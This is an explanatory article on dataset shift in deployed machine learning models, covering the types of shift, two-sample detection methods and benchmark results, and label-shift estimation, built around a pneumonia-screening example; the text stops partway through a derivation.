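# Detecting and responding to dataset shift in deployed machine learning

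## What dataset shift is and why models fail silently

A machine learning model is a program whose rule comes from examples instead of a programmer's instructions. A classifier, one of the most common kinds, takes an input such as an X-ray image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Its answers are reliable only while new data resemble the examples. Dataset shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ statistically from the data it learned from, and most models give no sign of it. It happens often, because hospitals buy new scanners, customers change their habits, and diseases come and go.

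*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes an imagined clinic that encounters dataset shift. In August, its developers train a pneumonia predictor on the previous year's chest X-rays, using physicians' diagnoses as labels; 0.1% of the patients in those data have pneumonia. For several months, the model flags about 0.1% of new X-rays, as expected. During one week in January, it flags 5%.

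Nobody has altered the model, so it still gives any image the answer it would have given in August. The images must have changed. There may be an outbreak, or the clinic may have a new scanner whose images trigger the model's rule even though patients are no sicker than before. In an outbreak, the staff should take the flags seriously and even suspect that the true rate is above 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare tends to underestimate it in doubtful cases. If the new scanner is the cause, they should distrust the flags. The clinic doesn't yet have the diagnoses for January's X-rays, so it can't use them to check which explanation is right.

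### Three ways for the data to change

Dataset shift is any difference between the source distribution p(x, y), which produces the training data, and the target distribution q(x, y), which produces the data the model receives in use. Each is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of an input x (here an X-ray) and a label y (here the diagnosis).

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

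p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The upright bar means "given". The first product multiplies how common each kind of image is by the probability of pneumonia given that image. The second multiplies how common pneumonia is by the probability that a patient with (or without) it produces such an image. Both give the same number, but each suggests a different guess about which part of the world has changed and which has stayed the same.

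In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outputs, p(y|x), stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the same objects still count as pedestrians.

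In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. This happens to a spam filter when the share of spam in the mail doubles but the spam itself reads the same as before.

Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of names for soft drinks, which vary across the United States. *dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for describing shifts, gives a more serious example from medicine. The definition of sepsis changed from the SIRS criteria, based on signs of inflammation, to the SOFA criteria, based on organ failure, so a patient with identical readings may count as septic under one definition but not the other.

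| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | population drift, feature drift |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | prior probability shift, target shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | the relation between x and y | in the pure case, p(x) | concept drift, conditional shift |

Inconsistent terminology makes the literature harder to read. "Shift" and "drift" are often interchangeable, and some authors have used "concept drift" for the whole subject. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which tried to settle the vocabulary, attributes the umbrella term "dataset shift" to the 2009 book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The book grew out of a workshop at the 2006 NIPS machine learning conference. The problem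 itself is older, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) traces work on changing class frequencies back to at least 1966.

### Why covariate shift and label shift rarely hold together

Suppose the pneumonia model's only input is whether the patient has a cough. In an epidemic, a cough becomes much stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was before. Lipton and colleagues use this case to show how the covariate shift assumption can fail.

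Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough, as do 10% of other patients. When 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, about 10% of all patients cough, and about 0.9% of those who cough have pneumonia. An outbreak then raises the pneumonia rate to 5%. This is label shift, because the disease still produces the same symptoms and p(x|y) is unchanged. But 14% of patients now cough, and 32% of those who cough have pneumonia. So p(y|x), which covariate shift requires to stay fixed, has risen about 36-fold.

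The general reason is Bayes' rule, which follows from the two factorisations:

q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

If the class frequencies change from p(y) to q(y) while q(x|y) still equals p(x|y), then q(y|x) will normally differ from p(y|x). The exception is when the input fully determines the label. If every cougher had pneumonia and nobody else did, an outbreak would produce more coughers, but a cough would still always indicate pneumonia, so the label shift and covariate shift assumptions would both hold. Dive into Deep Learning calls such cases degenerate.

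The two assumptions lead to different estimates, and the clinic's data cannot show which is right. The clinic observes only that the share of coughers has risen from 10% to 14%. An analyst who assumes label shift will conclude that 5% of patients have pneumonia. One who assumes covariate shift will keep applying the old 0.9% to each cougher and conclude that about 0.13% do. Both accounts fit the observed coughs exactly. Tasche states more generally that no amount of labeled source data and unlabeled target data can distinguish the two kinds of shift. The analyst has to choose between them using information from outside the data.

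### What causes what

Assumptions about what stays the same when data shift usually rest on a view about causes. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) distinguish between predicting effects from causes (causal prediction) and predicting causes from effects (anticausal prediction). They assume that the mechanism turning a cause into its effect is independent of how often each cause occurs, so a change in the frequency of causes gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change.

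Predicting lung cancer from smoking habits is a causal problem. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the 2009 book, imagines a public smoking ban that changes how much people smoke. The ban alters p(x), but the risk that goes with a given habit, p(y|x), stays the same, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label comes before the input. If people start writing more 7s, p(y) changes while 7s look the same as before, which is label shift. Diagnosis from symptoms is also anticausal, so Lipton and colleagues assume label shift for the pneumonia clinic and use that assumption to estimate the new class frequencies. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), which looks back on this line of work, reports that many classifiers turned out to be anticausal.

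The causal view also resolves an overlap in the definitions. Label shift changes p(y|x), as the cough example showed, so read literally, the definitions would count it as concept shift too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid this by defining concept shift according to the causal direction. When inputs cause labels, they use the term only for a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed; when labels cause inputs, only for a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed.

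Schölkopf and colleagues make a conceptual argument and say that it proves no theorems. It also assumes that no hidden factor influences both input and label. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that when one does, neither covariate shift nor label shift is strictly true, though label shift may still be a fair approximation. For example, a cold winter could bring both more pneumonia and an older, frailer mix of patients. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) notes that such simultaneous changes are common in real data. The direction of causation can also be debatable. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat credit card fraud as a causal problem, because the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, but one could equally argue that the thief's intention produces the behaviour, which would make the problem anticausal.

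Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even when p(y|x) stays the same. A model is fitted to finite data, and the fit is good where training examples were plentiful. If the new inputs fall where examples were scarce, the relationship the model learned may be badly wrong there.

### Why a good test score gives no warning

The standard way to check a model before release is to set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part set aside. This guards well against a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it does nothing against dataset shift.

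The method assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example, past or future, is a separate draw from one unchanging distribution. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, call this the fundamental assumption behind most machine learning. A random held-out set satisfies it by construction because it comes from the same data as the training set and shares that data's peculiarities. The test score therefore estimates the error under p, but the clinic needs to know the error under q.

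Dive into Deep Learning describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from sick patients, so the company collected blood from university students instead. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a held-out test would have shown the same accuracy. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and drinking, and the classifier could have relied on those differences without detecting the disease. The same chapter describes a roadside detector for self-driving cars that was trained partly on images from a game engine. It did very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

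A test set from a later month or a different hospital is a better check because it can expose a shift that has already happened, but it cannot expose future shifts.

### Failing silently and failing loudly

Ordinary software has some protection against unexpected inputs. If a function expects a number and receives a word, the compiler may reject the program before it runs. If it doesn't, the program may throw an exception, an error signal that halts the operation unless other code handles it. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) contrasts this with machine learning systems, which depend heavily on the properties of their inputs but tend to fail silently.

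A classifier is a mathematical function that accepts any input in the right format. A medical image from a new scanner has the right number of pixels, so it passes every format check. The last step of a typical neural network then converts its internal scores into probabilities that add up to one across the known labels, so one label always ranks highest. Because no label means "these data are unlike the training data", the network would return a diagnosis even for a holiday photograph cropped to the right size.

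A system fails loudly when it warns that the data no longer fit the model's assumptions, instead of returning a confident wrong answer. The warning has to come from an additional check built around the model. In 2018 Rabanser and colleagues wrote that machine learning systems in practice rarely inspected incoming data for shift. Expectations have since risen, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes monitoring for drift as central to running such systems.

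### When is a difference large enough for an alarm?

Batches of X-rays differ by chance even when nothing has changed, so the added check needs a rule for telling real change from chance. The usual tool is a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do, and the test computes a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. The test raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.05, a common choice.

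Suppose the pneumonia model flags 2 of 2,000 X-rays from the autumn and 8 of 2,000 from a later week. If nothing has changed, each of those ten flags was about equally likely to land in either set, so the chance of eight or more landing in the later set is 56 in 1,024, or 5.5%. That is the p-value for a test that looks only for increases, and it is just above the threshold, so the alarm stays off. A split of 1 and 9 would have given 1.1% and set off the alarm.

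The false alarm rate of such a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when nothing has changed. With ten flags, the test raises an alarm if nine or more are in the later set, so the rate is about 1%. The test's power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a shift has occurred. If the true rate of flags has quadrupled, each flag has an 80% chance of being in the later set, and the clinic would detect the increase only 38% of the time.

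More data helps a great deal. With 8,000 X-rays on each side there would be about forty flags, and 26 or more in the later set would suffice for an alarm. The false alarm rate would be 4%, still under the limit, and the power against the same fourfold increase about 99%. With a fixed amount of data there is only a trade: a stricter threshold brings fewer false alarms and more missed shifts. (January's jump to 5% is an easy case. Two thousand X-rays would contain about a hundred flags, against two in the autumn.)

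An alarm of this kind means that the inputs have probably changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before. Distributions change all the time, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, and many of the changes are benign. A harmful shift is one that raises the model's error by more than its operator will tolerate. Some harmful shifts raise no alarm, because no test on inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves p(x) unchanged. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports experiments in which such shifts destroyed the accuracy of models for tabular data while the detector stayed at its no-shift level.

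## Testing whether a batch of data has shifted

Counting flags reduces each X-ray to a single yes or no. A new scanner could alter every image in a batch without changing the number of flags much, and the clinic would not notice. Comparing the images themselves would be more sensitive, but even a small image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the classical two-sample tests work well only with one number per example.

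Rabanser and colleagues studied a pipeline that avoids this problem in two steps. It reduces each input to a few numbers, then runs a two-sample test on those numbers to compare a batch of source data held back from training with a batch of target data. The target batch needs no labels, so the clinic could run such a test in January without waiting for diagnoses. Each step can be done in several ways, and the researchers wanted to know which combination of methods detects a shift from the fewest examples.

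### Why raw pixels are hard to test

The simplest choice is to skip the reduction and test the pixels directly. The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. Testing every pixel separately on MNIST requires 784 tests, and any of them may raise a false alarm by chance. Each test therefore needs a much stricter threshold than 0.05, which may cause the tests to miss a modest change in a few pixels.

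The alternative, comparing whole images by how far apart they lie, has its own weakness. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates it with two bell-shaped clouds of points that have the same spread and whose centres lie one standard deviation apart in a single coordinate. Adding coordinates that contain only noise, of the same kind for both clouds, removes none of the information that separates them, but the distances between points then reflect mostly noise. For the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance-based statistic explained below, the paper's formula gives a true value of about 0.033 in 10 dimensions and 0.0004 in 1,000. A value that small is hard to tell from zero with a limited sample, and in the paper's simulations the power of the test fell as dimensions were added.

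Earlier experiments had suggested that such tests still work well in high dimensions. Reddi and colleagues point out that some of these experiments moved the centre of the data in every coordinate, so each added dimension provided more evidence of the shift. Real image shifts can change every pixel, as when a scanner uses a brighter exposure, or very few, as when a small marker appears in the corner of each X-ray.

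### Reducing an image to a few numbers

Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the source images vary most and describes each image by its position along them. The first direction accounts for as much of the variation as possible, and each later direction accounts for as much as possible of what remains. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 directions, which account for roughly 80% of the variation in CIFAR-10.

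A sparse random projection multiplies the image by a random matrix of mostly zeros, so each of the 32 resulting numbers is the sum of some randomly chosen pixels minus the sum of others. This takes less computation than PCA because it doesn't search for good directions, and it roughly preserves the distances between images.

An autoencoder is a neural network made up of an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers (again 32), and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image. The shift test uses only the encoder. The researchers also tried an untrained encoder with random weights, which works as a random projection with non-linear steps added.

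Another way to reduce the dimension of the data is to run it through the classifier already in use. Its class probabilities, or softmax outputs, turn an image from MNIST or CIFAR-10 into ten numbers. Lipton and colleagues proposed this method as black box shift detection and proved that testing the predictions is enough under label shift if the classifier meets certain conditions. *MAGDiff* (2023) notes that the method has no such guarantee for covariate shift. The method is practical because the model computes these numbers anyway, so an operator can add a shift detector to a model trained years ago. A cruder version keeps only the predicted label.

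### From numbers to an alarm

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two sets of single numbers. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of source numbers at or below z, and F_q(z) the same share for the target. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

Suppose the test compares the probabilities that a digit classifier assigns to "7" in a batch of 100 source images and a batch of 100 target images. If 75 source images but only 55 target images get a probability of 0.1 or less, the gap at that point is 0.20. If no other gap is larger, the p-value is about 0.04, which triggers an alarm at the 0.05 threshold. The test requires no assumptions about the shape of the two distributions and can detect a change in spread as well as in the average.

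Ten softmax outputs require ten such tests. If each had a 5% false alarm rate and they were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 40% of batches where nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/10 = 0.005, and the pipeline raises an alarm only if any of the ten p-values is below that. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false alarm rate stays at or below 10 × 0.005 = 5%. This holds even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here because the ten probabilities add up to one.

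The correction reduces the test's power to detect a shift. In the example of the sevens, a gap of 0.20 would no longer be enough; it would have to be about 0.25. The significance threshold is 0.0016 with 32 numbers per image and 0.00006 with 784 pixels.

For predicted labels, which are categories, the researchers used Pearson's chi-squared test. It starts from a table with a row for each batch and a column for each class. Each cell holds an observed count O, and E is the count to expect if both batches had the same class frequencies. The statistic adds up the discrepancies over all cells:

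X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose the classifier labels 100 of 1,000 source digits as zeros but only 60 of 1,000 target digits, and the other nine classes are equally common within each batch. The expected count of zeros is 80 in each batch, so those two cells contribute 400/80 + 400/80 = 10 to the statistic. The other eighteen cells add about 0.9 between them. With ten classes, the statistic must exceed 16.9 to indicate a shift at the 0.05 level, so the test would miss the loss of 40% of the zeros. The threshold allows for chance variation in all ten classes, which makes a change in only one harder to detect.

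The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the numbers at once and so needs no Bonferroni correction. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. Rabanser and colleagues used

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ, which fixes the scale, to the median distance between points in the two batches combined. For n source points x and m target points x′, the estimate is

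MMD² = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(nm)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out pairs of a point with itself. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains, these terms are averages of similarity within each batch and between the batches. If nothing has shifted, a source point is on average as similar to a target point as to another source point, and the terms cancel. If the average similarity were 0.6 within each batch and 0.5 between them, the estimate would be 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With this kernel the true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so in principle the test can detect any difference, given enough data.

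The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the two batches, splits them at random into batches of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD. Repeating this many times shows how large the MMD gets by chance. If 3 of 999 random splits match or exceed the original value, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004.

MMD is slow on large batches because the kernel has to compare every pair of points. Two batches of 1,000 contain about 2 million pairs, and two batches of 10,000 contain about 200 million. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues ran their MMD tests on no more than 1,000 target images.

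### Training a classifier to tell old data from new

The remaining method trains a new model to detect the shift. A domain classifier learns to tell source data from target data, and if it does better than guessing on examples it has not seen, the two distributions differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Label every source example 0 and every target example 1.
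2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compute the probability of reaching that accuracy by guessing.

The last step is a binomial test. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier has a 50% chance of getting each answer right, whatever it has learned. With 100 test examples, it would get 59 or more right by chance 4.4% of the time, so 59 correct answers are enough to raise an alarm.

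Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive an approximate formula for the power:

power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here n is the number of test examples, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate. A domain classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would detect the shift 64% of the time with 100 test examples. One with a true accuracy of 55% would detect it 26% of the time with 100 examples and 94% of the time with 1,000.

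The formula also shows a tradeoff in splitting the data. More training examples make the classifier more accurate, which raises ε, but leave fewer for the test, which lowers n. A small batch may not have enough for either purpose. In *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016) found in simulations that tests based on accuracy detect differences less often than tests designed for the purpose. They considered this inefficient use of data as one possible cause. Another is that accuracy can take only certain values. With ten test examples, eight correct answers have a p-value of 5.5% and nine have 1.1%, so a test meant to allow a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of only 1.1% and needlessly loses power.

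Unlike the other methods, a domain classifier scores individual examples, so after an alarm an engineer can look at the images it most confidently assigned to the target and often see what has changed. Rabanser and colleagues tried to get similar information from the other tests by searching for examples whose removal would raise the p-value, but called the results unremarkable. They also used the domain classifier's top examples to judge whether a shift is harmful, which is a separate question from detection.

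### How many shifts did each method detect?

To compare the methods, Rabanser and colleagues created ten artificial shifts in the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each shift, they altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned and drew between 10 and 10,000 target images. They repeated every setting on five random splits of the data, and also ran the tests on unshifted data to check for false alarms. They used a ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network of moderate size, as both the label classifier and the domain classifier.

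The table gives the percentage of shifts that a selection of the methods detected, averaged over both collections and all ten shifts.

| Reduction | Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 12 | 33 | 56 | 77 |
| Trained autoencoder | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 18 | 38 | 55 | 69 |
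| PCA | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Random projection | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 15 | 27 | 55 | 68 |
| None (raw pixels) | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Predicted label | Chi-squared | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | Binomial | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | – |
| Softmax outputs | MMD | 16 | 35 | 50 | – |
| None (raw pixels) | MMD | 14 | 28 | 55 | – |

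Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the softmax outputs did best overall, detecting 47% of shifts at 100 images and 79% at 10,000. The domain classifier detected 21% and 67%. Using only the predicted label detected far fewer shifts than using the softmax outputs, since a shift that lowers a classifier's confidence may leave most of its predicted labels unchanged. The researchers were surprised that many separate tests with a Bonferroni correction did about as well as the MMD, which considers all the numbers together.

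With 10,000 images, tests on raw pixels detected 72% of shifts, more than tests on data reduced by PCA, a random projection or a trained autoencoder. With 100 images, tests on raw pixels did as well as those using PCA and better than those using the random projection. Making the data smaller therefore did not help by itself. The reduction also had to keep the features affected by the shift, which the softmax outputs seem to have done for most of the ten shifts.

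Averages over ten shifts also conceal how much the shifts differed. For the softmax outputs with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, Rabanser and colleagues report these detection rates:

| Shift | What the researchers did | 100 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small noise | Added random noise of standard deviation 1 to the pixels | 3% | 10% |
| Medium noise | The same with standard deviation 10 | 13% | 37% |
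| Large noise | The same with standard deviation 100 | 63% | 100% |
| Small image change | Rotated, moved and zoomed images slightly | 30% | 93% |
| Medium image change | The same, more strongly | 67% | 100% |
| Large image change | The same, with rotations of up to 90° | 70% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Made tiny pixel changes calculated to mislead the classifier | 43% | 90% |
| Knock-out | Removed images of one class | 7% | 70% |
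| Image change and knock-out | Combined the medium image change with removal of one class | 93% | 100% |
| Image change and one class only | Kept a single class and applied the medium image change | 100% | 100% |

Small noise was nearly undetectable even with 10,000 images. (The paper's text lists medium noise among both the easy and the hard shifts, but in its figures it is clearly among the hard ones.) The knock-out is hard to detect because each class makes up about a tenth of the data, so removing 10% of one class removes only about one image in a hundred. This is the less reassuring result for the clinic, because an outbreak also changes class frequencies, and a moderate one would be hard to detect in a small batch.

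Each rate in this second table appears to come from thirty runs, one for each combination of two collections, three percentages and five splits. A difference of a few points between two rates therefore means little, though a difference between 10% and 100% is certainly real.

Shifts were also easier to detect when more of the images were altered. When the researchers altered 10% of the images, the softmax tests detected 25% of shifts at 100 images and 66% at 10,000. When they altered half, the rates were 53% and 85%. A hospital that replaced one scanner in ten would have a shift that is harder to detect, because nine ordinary images would dilute every unusual one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for spotting single unusual inputs may work better in such cases.

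### A shift inside MNIST

The researchers also ran their tests on MNIST's original training and test sets. The pipeline flagged a shift between them, although thousands of studies have treated the two sets as samples from one distribution. Many of the images that the domain classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The researchers averaged the sixes in each set and found that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred.

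A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. The researchers chose the digit six after looking at the data, which makes a low p-value easier to find. But even if they had tested all ten digits and made the threshold ten times stricter, the p-value would still have been far below it. The shift does no noticeable harm to a digit classifier, but it shows that a sensitive test with enough images can find differences in data that everyone believed to be uniform.

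In another experiment the researchers used COIL-100, a set of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. When they shuffled views from all angles into both batches, the tests found no shift. When they put the angles from 0° to 175° in one batch and the rest in the other, the tests detected one, although the object classifier was as accurate as before.

### What a reduction can hide

Any reduction from thousands of numbers to ten maps many different images to the same result. A shift can therefore change the images without changing the reduced numbers, and no test on those numbers will detect it, however large the batch. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this but speculate that such shifts are very rare unless an attacker designs them.

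Small noise is nearly a counterexample. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, repeated the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments with a better domain classifier. At 10,000 images, it detected small noise in 80% of runs when trained on raw pixels, but in only 3% when trained on the softmax outputs, because the noise changed the images but hardly changed the label classifier's probabilities. Missing the noise may be acceptable if the operator cares only about the model's answers, but it is less acceptable if the noise is the first sign of a failing sensor.

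One remedy is to test the embeddings, the longer lists of numbers from which the network derives its scores. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes two detectors for one classifier. One runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the final scores, and the other computes the MMD on the embeddings. If the embeddings shift but the distribution of scores stays the same, only the MMD detector can detect the change.

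Other limits come from the design of the experiments. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, found it odd to average results over MNIST and CIFAR-10, two datasets of very different difficulty. Another noted that the study covered only images and ignored dependence over time. Each day's batch of X-rays is related to the previous day's, and a clinic that tests daily will accumulate false alarms, so a single test's 5% false-alarm rate is a poor guide to a year of monitoring. Most of the shifts were also simulated. Adding noise or rotating digits gives the researcher exact control, but a new scanner may change contrast, sharpness and patient mix together.

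### Results from later comparisons

Later work has addressed some of the domain classifier's weaknesses. Kübler and colleagues replaced the fixed network with AutoGluon, which automatically tries many kinds of model and combines the best, and by default gave it five minutes to train. Because accuracy counts a barely correct prediction the same as a confident correct one, they instead used the difference between the model's average scores on source and target data as the test statistic. They proved that, for large samples, training the model to minimise squared error also maximises the power of this test.

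On raw pixels, Kübler and colleagues' method detected 46% of shifts at 100 images and 87% at 10,000, against 47% and 79% for the original softmax tests. Most of the gain over the 2019 domain classifier came from better training. When they went back to yes-or-no answers, their classifier still detected 43% of shifts at 100 images, about twice the original 21%, and 86% at 10,000. They also tested two newer versions of the MMD. The one that combines several kernels detected 43% and 79%, and the one that learns its kernel with a neural network detected 36% and 65%.

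Their figures for the knock-out shift are hard to reconcile with the original ones. They report a detection rate of 50% at 100 images on raw pixels, compared with 7% for the softmax tests. Even with every zero removed, the two batches differ in only about one image in ten, so the shift is hard for any test to detect with 100 images. The two groups probably simulated the shift differently, so their detection rates for it should not be compared directly.

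Softmax outputs remain the usual recommendation for small batches. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) describes them as the best method overall in the original experiments and considers domain classifiers unsuitable when data are scarce. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) summarises a benchmark by Koch and colleagues in which domain classifiers and softmax tests both detected the shifts, and their sensitivity depended on the number of images. MMD was less accurate in that benchmark.

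The ranking also held on a larger scale. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and three kinds of network. They measured how often a detector scores a shifted batch higher than an unshifted one, so guessing would give 50%. With a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet-18, the softmax tests reached 61% on batches of 10 images, 89% on 100 and 99% on 500. The MMD on the same outputs reached 73% on 100 images and only 85% on 1,000. Part of that gap may come from the set-up, because the researchers gave the MMD at most 1,000 source images to limit computation, while the other tests could use 49,000.

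NeurIPS's main criticism of the 2019 paper was that it lacked any comparison with methods that do not start from a two-sample test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also made this comparison, using two scores designed to spot single unusual inputs and comparing their averages across batches. With 1,000 images and a ResNet-50, these scores reached only about 90%, while the softmax tests were almost perfect.

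Their own detector did even better on small batches, scoring more than 90% with 50 images for all three networks. It uses the source data once, to set confidence thresholds that a known share of source inputs should exceed. In use, it counts how many new inputs exceed each threshold and raises an alarm if too few do. Since it keeps only the thresholds, it takes half a millisecond per decision, whereas the softmax tests took 95 seconds in a simulated case with a million source images. However, it responds only to falling confidence, so it would miss a shift that made the model more confident, rightly or wrongly.

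All of these comparisons relied mainly on altered or specially selected images. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, used collections of aerial photographs assembled by different groups in different places with different equipment. They trained three networks on one collection and applied them to two others, keeping only the classes that the collections shared. An operator would want to know about this shift, because accuracy fell in every case. The accuracy of a ResNet-18, for example, dropped from 98% to 84% on the UCMerced collection.

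The researchers then ran detectors from two open-source monitoring libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally helped, but how much they helped varied widely. With the ResNet-18 on UCMerced, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test, a relative of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that adds up squared gaps instead of taking the largest, detected the shift at a consistently high rate even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which measures the difference between two distributions, rarely detected the shift in small windows but improved as they grew. A detector's performance could also change with the network or the target collection. Almansour and Tonguz therefore advise choosing a detector based on its results under the conditions where it will be used.

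The measure counts only the shifted windows that set off an alarm, so a detector that raises too many false alarms would also score well. The photograph collections differ from one another in several ways at once, so an operator cannot tell from the results which difference a detector responded to.

The study also timed the detectors. Alibi-Detect's Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran faster than NannyML's. Alibi-Detect's MMD, which ran on a graphics processor, took less time than the methods that ran on an ordinary processor, despite the number of pairs it has to compare. These timings exclude the wait for a window to fill, which depends on how fast images arrive. A drone that takes a photograph every second fills a window of 64 in about a minute, while a small clinic might need several days.

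## Estimating and correcting for label shift

After a dataset shift alarm, a clinic still has to find out how many of its patients are ill and how much to trust each of the model's scores. If the change is a label shift, the clinic can estimate both without new diagnoses.

### From flags to cases

Suppose that 10% of the patients in another clinic's source data have pneumonia. On held-out source data, the model flags 80% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and 5% of those who don't (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of all patients. This overstates the prevalence (the share of patients who have pneumonia) because there are so many healthy patients that false flags outnumber missed cases.

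Later, the model flags 20% of a new batch. Under label shift, both ill and healthy patients produce the same kinds of X-ray as before, so an unchanged model still flags 80% of one group and 5% of the other. If the new prevalence is q, then

0.20 = 0.80q + 0.05(1 − q)

q = (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20

Prevalence has doubled to 20%. The model also flags 20% of patients, but only by coincidence, because missed cases and false flags each amount to 4% of patients at this prevalence. At a prevalence of 40%, the model would flag 35%.

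Epidemiologists have long used this correction for screening tests. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) calls the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence and gives the adjustment. Gart and Buck's *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (1966) has an earlier version in its probabilistic model. Lipton and colleagues learned of this precursor only after submitting their own paper on classifiers.

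### Black Box Shift Estimation

Lipton and colleagues worked out the method for any number of classes and named it Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), because it needs only the model's outputs. Let ŷ be the label that the model predicts. Then

q(ŷ) = Σ q(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) w(y), where w(y) = q(y)/p(y)

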